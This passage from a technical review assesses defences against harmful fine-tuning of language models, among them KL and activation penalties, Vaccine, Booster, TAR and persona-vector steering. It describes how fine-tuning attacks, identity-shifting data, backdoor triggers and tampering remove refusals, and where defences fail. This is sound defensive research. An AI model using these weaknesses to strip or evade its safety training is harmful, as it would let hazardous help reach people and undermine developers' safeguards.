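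To test whether these tokens matter, they changed the model's scores for them while it generated answers. Adding a constant to the scores of all 50 cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens left it at 35.0%. This drop is hard to interpret without a check on coherence, since a model pushed towards "I", "cannot" and "but" at every step may not be writing usable answers. Banning the 50 tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%, which is weak support for the claim that safety depends strongly on them.

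During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty over the 50 tokens only. The reference is the starting model's probabilities, multiplied by each token's average difference and rescaled to sum to one. The tuned model's probabilities are not weighted this way, so the penalty is above zero even before training starts, and it pushes the model towards the words most typical of refusals. PACT therefore does slightly more than keep the model close to its starting point, which may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 9.5% before training on contaminated mathematics data to 0% afterwards.

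The starting model is also least useful as a reference on harmful training examples, where it matters most. To compute a KL term on such an example, it has to read the harmful answer up to the current token, and after three sentences of bomb-making instructions it no longer gives much probability to a refusal. PACT deals with this by mixing in a second set of predictions, which the starting model makes from the answer so far without seeing the user's request. A gate sets the proportions, depending on how widely each set of predictions spreads its probability over the safety tokens. The gate is a sigmoid of a difference that always lies between −1 and 1, so it stays between 0.27 and 0.73 before PACT decays it at later positions.

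An ablation on news classification with 10% harmful data added the pieces one at a time.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL over 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| … with weights | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| … with the second reference | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
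| … with decay at later positions | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

The uniform penalty left the model unsafe, as Wang and colleagues expected, but it did not hurt accuracy, so this experiment shows only the first of the two failures they describe. Most of the improvement on HarmBench came from correcting the reference. Choosing the tokens accounts for four points on HarmBench and eleven on StrongREJECT. A uniform KL penalty with the corrected reference might do nearly as well, so it would be an informative comparison.

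When 10% of the training data was harmful, PACT kept HarmBench attack success at 29.5% or below across four models and three tasks, compared with 77% to 95% for ordinary training. Task accuracy stayed within about three points or improved. When the news data contained nothing harmful, ordinary training was already safe, with 8.0% attack success on HarmBench. PACT lowered that to 6.0% but also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. These results all come from Wang and colleagues' own tests.

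### Changing the strength during training

If a strong penalty is right for harmful examples and a weak one for ordinary examples, the obvious move is to vary λ. Goel and colleagues do this with a risk score s between 0 and 1 for each batch of training data. The loss is

L = (1 − β) L_task + β KL(tuned‖starting), with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) s,

so a risky batch mostly teaches the model to stay as it was, and a harmless batch mostly teaches it the task. In terms of the earlier example, β = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0.9 to λ = 9.

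The score comes from one of two sources. The first is a linear probe on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes an answer. The probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. The second, which takes more compute, is a separate language model that rates the harmfulness of generated answers from 1 to 5.

When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 purely harmful examples, adaptive regularization kept attack success between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to the starting rates. The token-wise objective did nearly as well on three of the models, but attack success reached about 14% on the two Qwen models. This test does not show whether adapting the penalty helps, because every batch is risky and the penalty therefore stays strong throughout. Goel and colleagues also tried data that were only partly harmful,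 and describe performance on Alpaca and school mathematics as competitive.

Adaptive regularization helped much less against an attack called identity shifting than it did on openly harmful data. In this attack, the training data teach the model that it is an absolutely obedient agent that answers every request with an agreeable opening. For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success was 3.4% before training, 22.8% after ordinary training, 20.2% with the token-wise objective and 16.0% with adaptive regularization. The method probably helped less because these examples do not look harmful and so get a low risk score. The probe version scores only the prompt, so it would also pass a bad answer to an innocent coding question as safe, although this kind of data produces emergent misalignment.

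The method also depends on how good its detector is, and anyone with a good detector could delete the risky examples, as GradShield does. When the detector flags a harmless example, though, adaptive weighting only reduces that example's influence, while deletion removes it entirely. Nobody outside the group appears to have tested adaptive weighting.

### Penalties on activations

Two models can give similar answers to the prompts in a dataset and still compute them differently inside. A second family of penalties therefore compares activations. The simplest version adds

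λ · E_x ‖ h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x) ‖²

to the loss, where h_θ(x) is the activation vector of the tuned model on input x and h_θ₀(x) that of the starting model. This is the idea behind LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2023 after finding that ordinary fine-tuning distorts a model's core features, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. The penalty is easy to compute and needs no theory of which features matter.

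However, a plain distance treats all directions in activation space alike, although some affect behaviour more than others. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples while a tight constraint held the activations near their starting values. Between steps 120 and 480, total drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Ordinary task training moved the activations further than that without any harmful data. They got the same result with the distance between weights, which methods such as Lisa and elastic weight consolidation rely on. That distance went from 0.90 at step 60 to 0.88 at step 600, while the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Harmless training had moved the weights by more than 2. So a limit that lets the model learn a task evidently also lets it lose its refusals.

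Lu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that so many combinations of weights produce a harmful answer that some always satisfy the constraint. To support this, they trained rank-1 LoRA adapters with a random, frozen input vector, so that only the output vector was trained. Harmful behaviour came back in every trial, and they infer that harmful directions are everywhere in the space of weights. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the frozen vector only determines how strongly each input triggers the update, and training can still make the update add any direction to the layer's output. If refusal depended on a single output direction, training could still find it. The result does show that restricting the inputs to a random direction gives no protection.

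### Anchoring only the safety directions

A more selective penalty measures drift along chosen directions. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) applies one to guard models, small classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. Organizations sometimes fine-tune their guards on data from their own field, and the researchers imitated this by fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples.

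For each of several layers, they record the starting model's activations on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. They subtract each group's mean, add extra rows that contain the difference between the two means multiplied by five, and take the 32 strongest directions U of the result. The penalty is

E_x Σ_layers ‖ F̂ ⊙ Uᵀ( h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x) ) ‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and F̂ weights the 32 directions. Drift outside those directions is free. Every 20 steps, the method compares the task gradient with the penalty gradient and raises λ if they conflict or lowers it if they agree, by at most 2.5% at a time.

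Hossain and colleagues call F̂ a Fisher weight, but they compute it as the average squared activation along each direction. The calculation uses no gradients, so F̂ shows where activations are large but does not measure how sensitive the safety behaviour is to a change.

The refusal rate of Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, fell from 85% to 0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 75% with the penalty. These rates come from a keyword search on 20 prompts, so they represent 17, 0 and 15 refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, the measured distance between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts was also exactly zero, and none of the 20 outputs was a refusal or a harmful answer. Training seems more likely to have broken the model outright than to have gradually weakened its safety behaviour.

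Refusal is also an odd measure for a classifier. Meta's LlamaGuard-3 refused only 5% of the prompts before fine-tuning, 15% after ordinary fine-tuning and 25% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The better evidence comes from tests of WildGuard, an open guard model built on Mistral-7B, on four benchmarks with another model as judge. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. However, requests about physical harm succeeded 10% of the time with the penalty and never without it. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the 38 distinct harmful prompts they used to build the directions. They did not test harmful fine-tuning data, and their results tables include no score for how well the guards learned the new material.

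One of their observations does support Lu and colleagues' point about distances. The penalty reduced Granite's drift along the safety directions by only 37% but restored most of its refusals. WildGuard drifted least of the three models under ordinary fine-tuning, yet its refusal rate still fell from 35% to 5%.

### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues argue that constraining weights alone or activations alone cannot be enough. Consider a layer that multiplies its input h₀ by its weights W₀. After fine-tuning, the weights have changed by ΔW and the input by Δh. Leaving out the small product of the two changes and the layer's nonlinearity, the output changes by

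Δy ≈ W₀Δh + ΔW h₀.

If a method keeps ΔW near zero, the term W₀Δh remains, so shifts from earlier layers still pass through the unchanged weights. Keeping Δh near zero on a set of reference prompts leaves ΔW unconstrained, and ΔW can change the output by any amount on a prompt outside that set.

The algebra is right, but it proves less than they claim. Activations on a given prompt change only because weights in earlier layers have changed. If every trained layer had an exact GuardSpace-style projector, Δh would be zero on the recorded prompts at every depth. Activations can still drift under weight constraints when the constraints cover only some of the trained matrices, when they hold only approximately, or when prompts differ from the recorded ones. All three are common, so the practical advice still holds.

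Their method, CWAC, constrains both the weights and the activations. On the weights, it uses a null-space projector built from harmful prompts that the starting model refuses. On the activations, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent an activation vector as a few active features from a very large dictionary. The researchers trained the autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model had refused. During fine-tuning, each batch also includes some harmful prompts, and the penalty is the squared change in the safety-related features on those prompts, which leaves the rest of the activation vector free to change.

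The table averages the harmful score and task accuracy over sentiment classification, news topics and school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, AsFT | Harmful score, CWAC | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 33.7 | 24.2 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
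| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 29.5 | 10.1 | 90.7% | 91.6% |

Each half of the method also worked fairly well alone. The projector beat most competing defences, and the activation penalty beat AsFT and the frozen safety layers of SPPFT, so calling either half "insufficient" is a matter of degree. The combination had the lowest harmful score on all four models. Its harmful score on Llama-2-7B was still 30.8 when half of the sentiment data were harmful, against 82.0 for ordinary training, and it rose to 68 at high learning rates.

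The evidence again comes only from the group that built the method. In a test on further tasks, Mistral's accuracy was 64.5% after ordinary training and 90.7% with CWAC. A 26-point gain from adding a constraint suggests that something was wrong with the ordinary run. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on openly harmful prompts, and that a good sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train.

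### Moving the anchor to the last layer

Lu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the redundancy they describe. If the interior of the network offers too many alternative routes, the anchor should be at the point that every route must pass through. A language model turns its final activation vector h into a score for each token t by the product

score(t) = hᵀwₜ,

where wₜ is a fixed vector for that token. This last step is called the unembedding layer, and their adapters leave it unchanged. To make a harmful token likely, training has to move h, whatever it does to the layers below.

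Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, works as follows.

1. Choose a few harmful requests as anchors. The default is eight, drawn at random from BeaverTails.
2. Run the starting model on each and store the final activation vector at the last token of the request.
3. During fine-tuning, add λ times the average squared distance between the tuned model's vectors on those requests and the stored ones, with λ = 50.

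Because h fully determines the next-token probabilities, this penalty is another form of output anchor, computed on harmful prompts. Unlike the KL penalty, it also penalizes changes in h that barely affect those probabilities. It covers only one position, so the model's first answer token to an anchor request stays the same while later tokens are free to change. That can be enough because, as Qi and colleagues explain, an answer that opens as a refusal usually continues as one.

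They trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes on 1,000 examples (700 for one of the four tasks), 10% of them harmful. The average harmful score was 70.7 with ordinary training and 5.7 with the anchor, while average task accuracy was nearly the same (78.1% and 78.2%). With the anchor, the harmful score on the sentiment task was 7.3 when 30% of the data was harmful. In a backdoor attack with the trigger present, it was 4.7, against 65.7 without a defence. Eight anchors made training about 7% slower, but a single anchor reduced the score from 67.8 to about 6.

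The best support for their reasoning comes from applying the same penalty at other depths. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30, and 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer. This fits what Lee and colleagues saw when they froze the lower layers and the damage moved to higher ones. If any layer above the constraint is trainable, training can use that layer to undo the constraint's effect.

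It is much less obvious why one anchor should protect against unrelated requests. Lu and colleagues found that the final activations of other harmful requests lay close to the anchor (an average distance of 2.5, against 6.8 for harmless requests), so holding one point in place may hold its neighbours too. This explanation is plausible for plainly harmful requests, but a dangerous request phrased like a homework question might lie among the harmless ones. The anchors and test requests also came from the same dataset, which favours the method. Lu and colleagues say that the method can't give a model safety it didn't start with and doesn't stop jailbreaks of the finished model. Measuring accuracy on sentiment and news topics also would not show whether the anchor makes a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

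These results also come from the method's developers. Their main comparison of five methods did not include a plain KL penalty on the same eight harmful requests, which would have shown how much of the protection comes from the choice of layer and how much from computing the anchor on harmful prompts.

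## Safety training that anticipates later disturbance

A penalty works only if the person fine-tuning the model applies it, so a developer cannot enforce it once the weights are public. The developer can instead change the safety training so that the model loses its refusals more slowly under whatever fine-tuning comes later. This protection is built into the weights, so the developer has to add it only once, however many people fine-tune the model. But the developer has to prepare for training data that nobody has collected yet.

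Most tests of this idea start with a pretrained model, usually Llama-2-7B. The researchers give it safety training themselves, using harmful requests from BeaverTails paired with safe answers. They then fine-tune it on an ordinary task mixed with harmful examples and compare it with a model that had ordinary safety training. The task is usually sentiment classification with 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

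### Training on disturbed activations

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) first measured how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's activations. They recorded the activations that each attention layer (which combines information from different tokens) produces on the safety examples, before and after fine-tuning. The distance between the two sets, which they call harmful embedding drift, grew with the share of harmful data, and so did the harmful score. The drift results directly from the change in weights.

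They conjecture that this drift breaks the safety behaviour. Lu and colleagues' experiments are evidence against a simple version of that claim, since the harmful score rose sharply while total drift hardly changed. A method can still help even if the conjecture isn't quite right.

Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers even when something disturbs its activations. It solves a min-max problem,

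min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε),

where L is the loss on safety example i and ε = (ε₁, …, ε_L) holds one disturbance for each layer, which the method adds to that layer's output. The inner maximization looks for the disturbance that most damages the safe answers, and ρ limits its total size over all layers. The outer minimization adjusts the weights w to withstand it.

For small disturbances the inner problem has a simple solution. Let gₗ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l. Then

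L(ε) ≈ L(0) + Σₗ εₗ · gₗ,

and the sum is largest when the disturbance points along the gradient:

εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together. Suppose there are two layers with one activation each, with gradients 3 and 4, and ρ = 2. Then ‖g‖ = 5, the disturbances are 1.2 and 1.6, and the loss rises by about 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. In general the rise is about ρ‖g‖. To a first approximation, then, Vaccine minimizes the safety loss plus ρ times the size of its gradient, which favours safe answers that don't depend delicately on the exact activations.

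Each training step runs as follows.

1. Run a batch of safety examples forward and backward through the model, and record gₗ at every layer.
2. Compute the disturbances εₗ.
3. Run the same batch again with each εₗ added to its layer's output, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that gradient and discard the disturbances.

The second pass roughly doubles training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama-2-7B, and adds about 0.1 GB to memory use.

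In the original tests with 10% harmful data, the model trained with Vaccine had a harmful score of 48.2% and an accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 55.2% and 94.4% for ordinary safety training. But the Vaccine model's harmful score was already 43.8% after safety training, before any task fine-tuning, so little can be learned from these figures about how Vaccine protects a model that starts out safe. Later tests used better safety data and are more informative.

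A larger ρ gives more protection but lowers accuracy. Raising it from 0.01 to 10 cut the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. Random noise in place of the computed disturbance protected less at comparable accuracy. The strongest noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6%, but accuracy fell to 46.6% on a task with two possible answers, so the model could no longer do the task.

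### Disturbing fewer layers

Vaccine disturbs every layer, so it must keep the activations and gradients of all of them in memory. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that disturbing every layer wastes memory and weakens the defence. When they disturbed only about the first 20 layers of Llama-2-7B, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.6%, compared with 23.8% when they disturbed all 32. They suggest that the last layers matter little to safety, and point out that the loss on harmful answers has small gradients there.

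Their method uses those gradients to choose the layers:

1. At regular intervals, run a batch of harmful examples and measure the size sₗ of the gradient at each layer's output.
2. Give layer l the probability pₗ = sₗ / Σ s.
3. At each training step, draw eight layers with these probabilities and freeze the others for that step.
4. Run Vaccine's two passes, disturbing and training only the eight.

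Safety training then needs 23.5 GB of memory, compared with 34.3 GB for Vaccine, so it fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. The harmful score was 15.0% and accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 23.8% and 92.0% for Vaccine. Disturbing a fixed block of the first 20 layers gave almost the same harmful score, so the random draw seems to save memory more than it improves safety. The number of disturbed layers matters little above a minimum. The harmful score was 20.4% with five layers, but stayed between 14% and 16% with eight to 17.

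It is less clear that the upper layers can be safely ignored when an attacker chooses which layers to train. Lee and colleagues removed refusal by changing only the top layers, and a model trained mostly to withstand changes to its lower layers might not resist that.

### Making harmful training slow

Vaccine's training data contain only safe answers. Other methods also use harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which are as easy to obtain from public datasets as safe answers. RepNoise (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards random noise, to destroy the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its weakness, which is that further training can give those activations structure again.

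Booster itself tries to make the loss on harmful answers hard to reduce. Let f(w) be the loss on safety examples and h(w) the loss on harmful ones. The method minimizes

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h( w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ ) ].

The second h is the harmful loss after one simulated harmful training step of length α. The bracket is therefore how much that step would lower the harmful loss, and λ sets how strongly to penalize that reduction.

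For a small step the bracket has a simpler form. Write u = ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ for the direction of the step. Then

h(w − αu) ≈ h(w) − α u · ∇h(w) = h(w) − α‖∇h(w)‖,

so the bracket is about α‖∇h(w)‖ and the whole objective is about f(w) + λα‖∇h(w)‖. Booster penalizes the slope of the harmful loss, and with the default settings λ = 5 and α = 0.1 the slope has weight 0.5. Vaccine has the same structure with a different slope, that of the safety loss with respect to the activations.

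The exact gradient of the bracket involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for billions of weights. Huang and colleagues leave them out and update with

∇f(w) + λ [ ∇h(w) − ∇h(w − αu) ].

This takes three forward and backward passes per step and raised the time for safety training from 0.54 to 1.86 hours. Leaving out the second derivatives should do little harm when α is small, because the omitted terms describe how u turns as the weights change, and a slight turn away from the steepest direction doesn't affect the loss to first order.

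Booster's safety training flattens the loss on harmful answers but raises it only slightly, from 1.58 in the pretrained model to 1.74, whereas ordinary safety training raises it to 3.92. The Booster model has learned to refuse, but it still assigns harmful answers about as much probability as the pretrained model did. It may therefore be worth testing whether it continues a harmful answer when someone else has written the opening.

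The harmful loss can also be flat at one point and steep further away. Take a model with a single weight and a harmful loss h(w) = 3 − w⁴. At w = 0 the slope is zero, and a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.0001, so Booster's penalty is close to zero. If training on the task data moves the weight to 0.5, the slope there is −0.5, and at w = 1 it is −4. Harmful examples that had no effect at the start now have a large one. Booster's penalty covers only the aligned weights and one short step around them, whereas a fine-tuning run takes thousands of steps.

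The test results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues kept 10% of the data harmful and varied the dataset size, which also changed the number of training steps. The table gives the harmful score after fine-tuning.

| Safety training | 500 examples | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.6% | 33.7% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| RepNoise | 13.3% | 32.1% | 58.2% | 68.6% | 73.1% |
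| Vaccine | 4.5% | 28.3% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Booster | 3.8% | 8.3% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 50.9% |

Booster did much better than the other three, and its average accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary safety training (93.7% against 91.6%). But its harmful score rose more than thirteenfold between the smallest dataset and the largest. With 2,500 examples, Vaccine and RepNoise performed almost the same as no defence. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, training ran for 100 passes instead of 20, and Booster lowered the harmful score only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

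Booster did better on newer models. Compared with ordinary safety training, it reduced the harmful score from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B, and the two methods' accuracy was within a point on both models. Huang and colleagues also tested general ability before any task fine-tuning. Gemma-2-9B solved 13.8% of school mathematics problems after ordinary safety training, 13.4% after Booster and 9.5% after Vaccine, so Vaccine lowered the score by nearly a third.

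Booster's protection depends heavily on its settings:

- Raising the step size α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%, far worse than ordinary safety training. Lowering it to 0.01 gave 4.7%.
- The harmful score was 5.2% with λ = 20, 23.4% with λ = 50 and 77.2% with λ = 100.
- Fifty harmful examples were enough for the simulated step, but with 20 the harmful score was 54.0%.
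- Cutting the safety examples from 5,000 to 500 raised the harmful score to 26.6%.

The failure at larger α makes sense if the penalty works by controlling the local slope, since a long step no longer measures that slope. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary from one task to another. This is a drawback because the developer has to choose one λ and one α before releasing the model, without knowing which tasks it will be fine-tuned for.

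### Safer content and firmer refusals

Vaccine disturbs activations and Booster disturbs weights, so a developer can use both in one training step. Huang and colleagues tried this with only 500 safety examples. Averaged over the five dataset sizes, the harmful score was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both. The combination improved slightly on Booster alone but needed an extra pass per step.

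*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (September 2026) builds a similar combination, called VaccineBooster, and examines which aspect of safety each part protects. Each training step computes Booster's harmful gradients, restores the original weights, runs Vaccine's two passes on the safety examples, and adds the results, taking about four passes in total. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B this way and then fine-tuned it on 500 purely harmful examples. They tested it on ten harmful prompts, using OpenAI's moderation service to score how harmful the answers were and a search for refusal phrases to count how often the model declined.

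| Safety training | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack | Moderation score after attack (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

Different methods do best on the refusal count and the content score, which can happen because a model can stop refusing and still answer harmlessly, as Lee and colleagues' partly frozen models often did. The researchers propose that disturbing activations mainly makes the content safer and that Booster's penalty mainly preserves refusals. Increasing ρ from 0.5 to 4 did lower the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, with no consistent effect on refusal. Changing λ had no clear effect on refusal either, so there is little evidence that Booster's penalty mainly preserves refusals.

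The distinction between content and refusal is useful whether or not the explanation holds, but the experiment is very weak evidence about these three methods. It used ten prompts, so the gap between 50% and 20% refusal is only three answers, and a second run of VaccineBooster with identical settings gave 40%. The experiment also had no task data and no comparison model with ordinary safety training.

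The "Booster" model in this experiment may also have been close to an undefended one, because the default λ was 0.001, whereas Booster's own default is 5. In Huang and colleagues' tests, even λ = 0.1 gave a harmful score of 25.6%, compared with 33.7% for ordinary safety training. If the model was effectively undefended, its 50% refusal rate would be the missing baseline, and neither defence would have helped refusal.

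### Rehearsing a whole attack

A natural response to the limits of flatness is to simulate more than one harmful step. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate 64 in a row. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), is for released weights, and the opponent they have in mind can fine-tune for several hundred steps but can't afford a large part of the cost of pretraining. They applied it mostly to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to keep the model from using hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security. The training problem is

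min_θ λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack on θ, L_TR is low when the attack has failed, and L_retain protects the model's other abilities. The procedure is:

1. Install an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this means training the activations on hazardous text towards fixed random vectors, which resembles RepNoise.
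2. Starting from the current weights θ, run an attack of 64 fine-tuning steps.
3. At intervals along the way, compute the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights.
4. Apply the average of these gradients to θ itself, as if they had been computed there. Differentiating through all 64 steps would be far too expensive.
5. In the same update, reduce L_retain, which is the prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance of the activations from those of the safeguarded model.
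6. Repeat 750 times.

The choice of L_TR mattered a good deal. When the goal was to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, the model learned to make that loss explode during the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. Huang and colleagues also had trouble with direct maximization, which left their model repeating a single word. Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximize the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text, which pushes the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens. The model eventually kept doing this throughout the simulated attack. Lengthening the simulated attack from eight steps to as many as 64 gave protection that lasted longer in the test, but took more computation.

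They tested the result with up to 26 attacks, most of which they had not simulated in training. The attacks varied in data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and whether they used full or LoRA training, and ran for 500 steps by default. They measured accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge. They measured general ability by MMLU accuracy, excluding the subjects related to each domain.

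| Domain | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | WMDP, RMU after attacks | General ability, no defence | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU but lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points. A developer can keep more general ability by accepting less protection. With λ_TR = 1 instead of 4, general ability in the biology case was 62.5%, and accuracy after the attacks was 39.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. After training on economics texts, the biology-safeguarded model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

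For refusal, the gain was much smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score on MT-Bench from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten, a noticeable loss of quality for a safeguard that still fails most of the time. In the same comparison, attacks on a RepNoise model succeeded 74.5% of the time, but that model was a Llama-2, so its result is only loosely comparable with TAR's.

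Tamirisa and colleagues report several weaknesses of their own:

- Protection varied against LoRA-style attacks and against some learning rates outside those they had simulated.
- One attack, which first trains on harmless text and then on biology text, broke an earlier version. Adding it to the simulated attacks lowered its result from 58.7% to 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but it also means that the protection depends partly on having thought of the attack.
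- In their first release, a software fault caused the test attacks to reuse data orders from training. Qi and colleagues, who tested the method independently, found that its protection at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this, and found consistent protection only up to 500 steps.
- When the safeguard holds, the attacked model also loses its general ability. This is the attacker's problem, but a biology laboratory with legitimate data could end up with a broken model as well.

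They conclude that such safeguards make misuse harder but that attackers can eventually get around them. Nobody can recall released weights, so a safeguard that fails after release fails permanently.

### The same defences on contaminated data

In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, attackers deliberately tried to restore hazardous knowledge. Liu and colleagues tested TAR in a milder setting, with harmful examples mixed into sentiment data, and compared it with Vaccine, RepNoise and their own method. The table gives harmful scores for each share of harmful data, and accuracy averaged over the five shares.

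| Safety training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 14.4% | 30.9% | 71.9% | 79.2% | 94.4% |
| RepNoise | 1.8% | 13.0% | 26.6% | 50.9% | 63.3% | 93.4% |
| Vaccine | 1.2% | 9.2% | 23.8% | 45.7% | 59.9% | 91.6% |
| TAR | 0.4% | 11.4% | 19.2% | 35.7% | 53.7% | 93.7% |
| Targeted Vaccine | 0.8% | 4.4% | 15.0% | 30.3% | 48.3% | 92.0% |

Whenever the data contained harmful examples, every method gave a lower harmful score than ordinary safety training, and the gap was widest when 20% of the data was harmful. But the harmful score rose with the harmful share under every method, and at 40% even the best one left the model giving harmful answers almost half the time. Targeted Vaccine's developers ran the comparison and did not include Booster, so the ranking of methods is less reliable than the trend. Vaccine's benefit at 10% harmful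 data was 7.0 points in the original tests, 5.4 in the Booster tests and 7.2 here, which makes it modest but unusually well established. RepNoise's benefit ranged from 1.6 to 4.4 points on this task.

The benefit also depends on the model. After ordinary safety training and fine-tuning on the same contaminated data, Gemma-2-2B had a harmful score of 68.3%, which Targeted Vaccine reduced to 25.6%. Qwen2-7B's score was only 2.6% after ordinary safety training, which left almost no room for improvement. In experiments for their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues also found that a defence's effect depends on the model's architecture and how much safety training it has had.

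These studies are also limited by their low learning rates for fine-tuning. In the tests of Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine, the learning rate for the task was 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate for safety training, and in the Booster tests it was a fiftieth of the safety-training rate. Low rates are reasonable when a provider runs the training and sets the rate. But someone who has downloaded the weights can choose a much higher rate, and a defence that slows harmful learning may then make little difference.

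A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can prepare the model beforehand and also anchor its weights during training. Huang and colleagues did this by pairing Booster with Lisa, which alternates between safety data and the customer's data while holding the weights near their recent values. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. The harmful score was 38.5% with Booster alone, 9.8% with Lisa alone and 2.0% with both. Adding Lisa to Booster lowered accuracy by about a quarter, from 21.3% to 16.1%, which was also the accuracy with Lisa alone.

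## Preventive steering along persona directions

Vaccine and Booster change the safety training so that the model can withstand later fine-tuning, whereas preventive steering acts during the task fine-tuning itself. Like Vaccine, it adds something to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Here the addition is a vector that points towards a trait the trainer does not want, such as malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making up facts). The reasoning is that if the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to learn it from the data.

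Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and call it "preventative" steering. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies the same idea through the prompt, by telling the model during training that it is malicious. Steering can target any disposition that a prompt can bring out, so it covers more traits than anchors built around refusal. But the trainer has to guess in advance which trait the model will learn from the data.

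### Extracting and adding the vector

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it does not. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, give the recipe for an "evil" vector:

1. Write questions that could bring out the trait. Have the model answer each one twice, once after the instruction "You are an evil assistant" with some further detail, and once after "You are a helpful assistant".
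2. Have another language model score both answers for evil from 0 to 100. Keep the pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
3. For each answer in a kept pair, average the activations at every layer over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the prompt.
4. At each layer, subtract the mean of the helpful answers from the mean of the evil ones.

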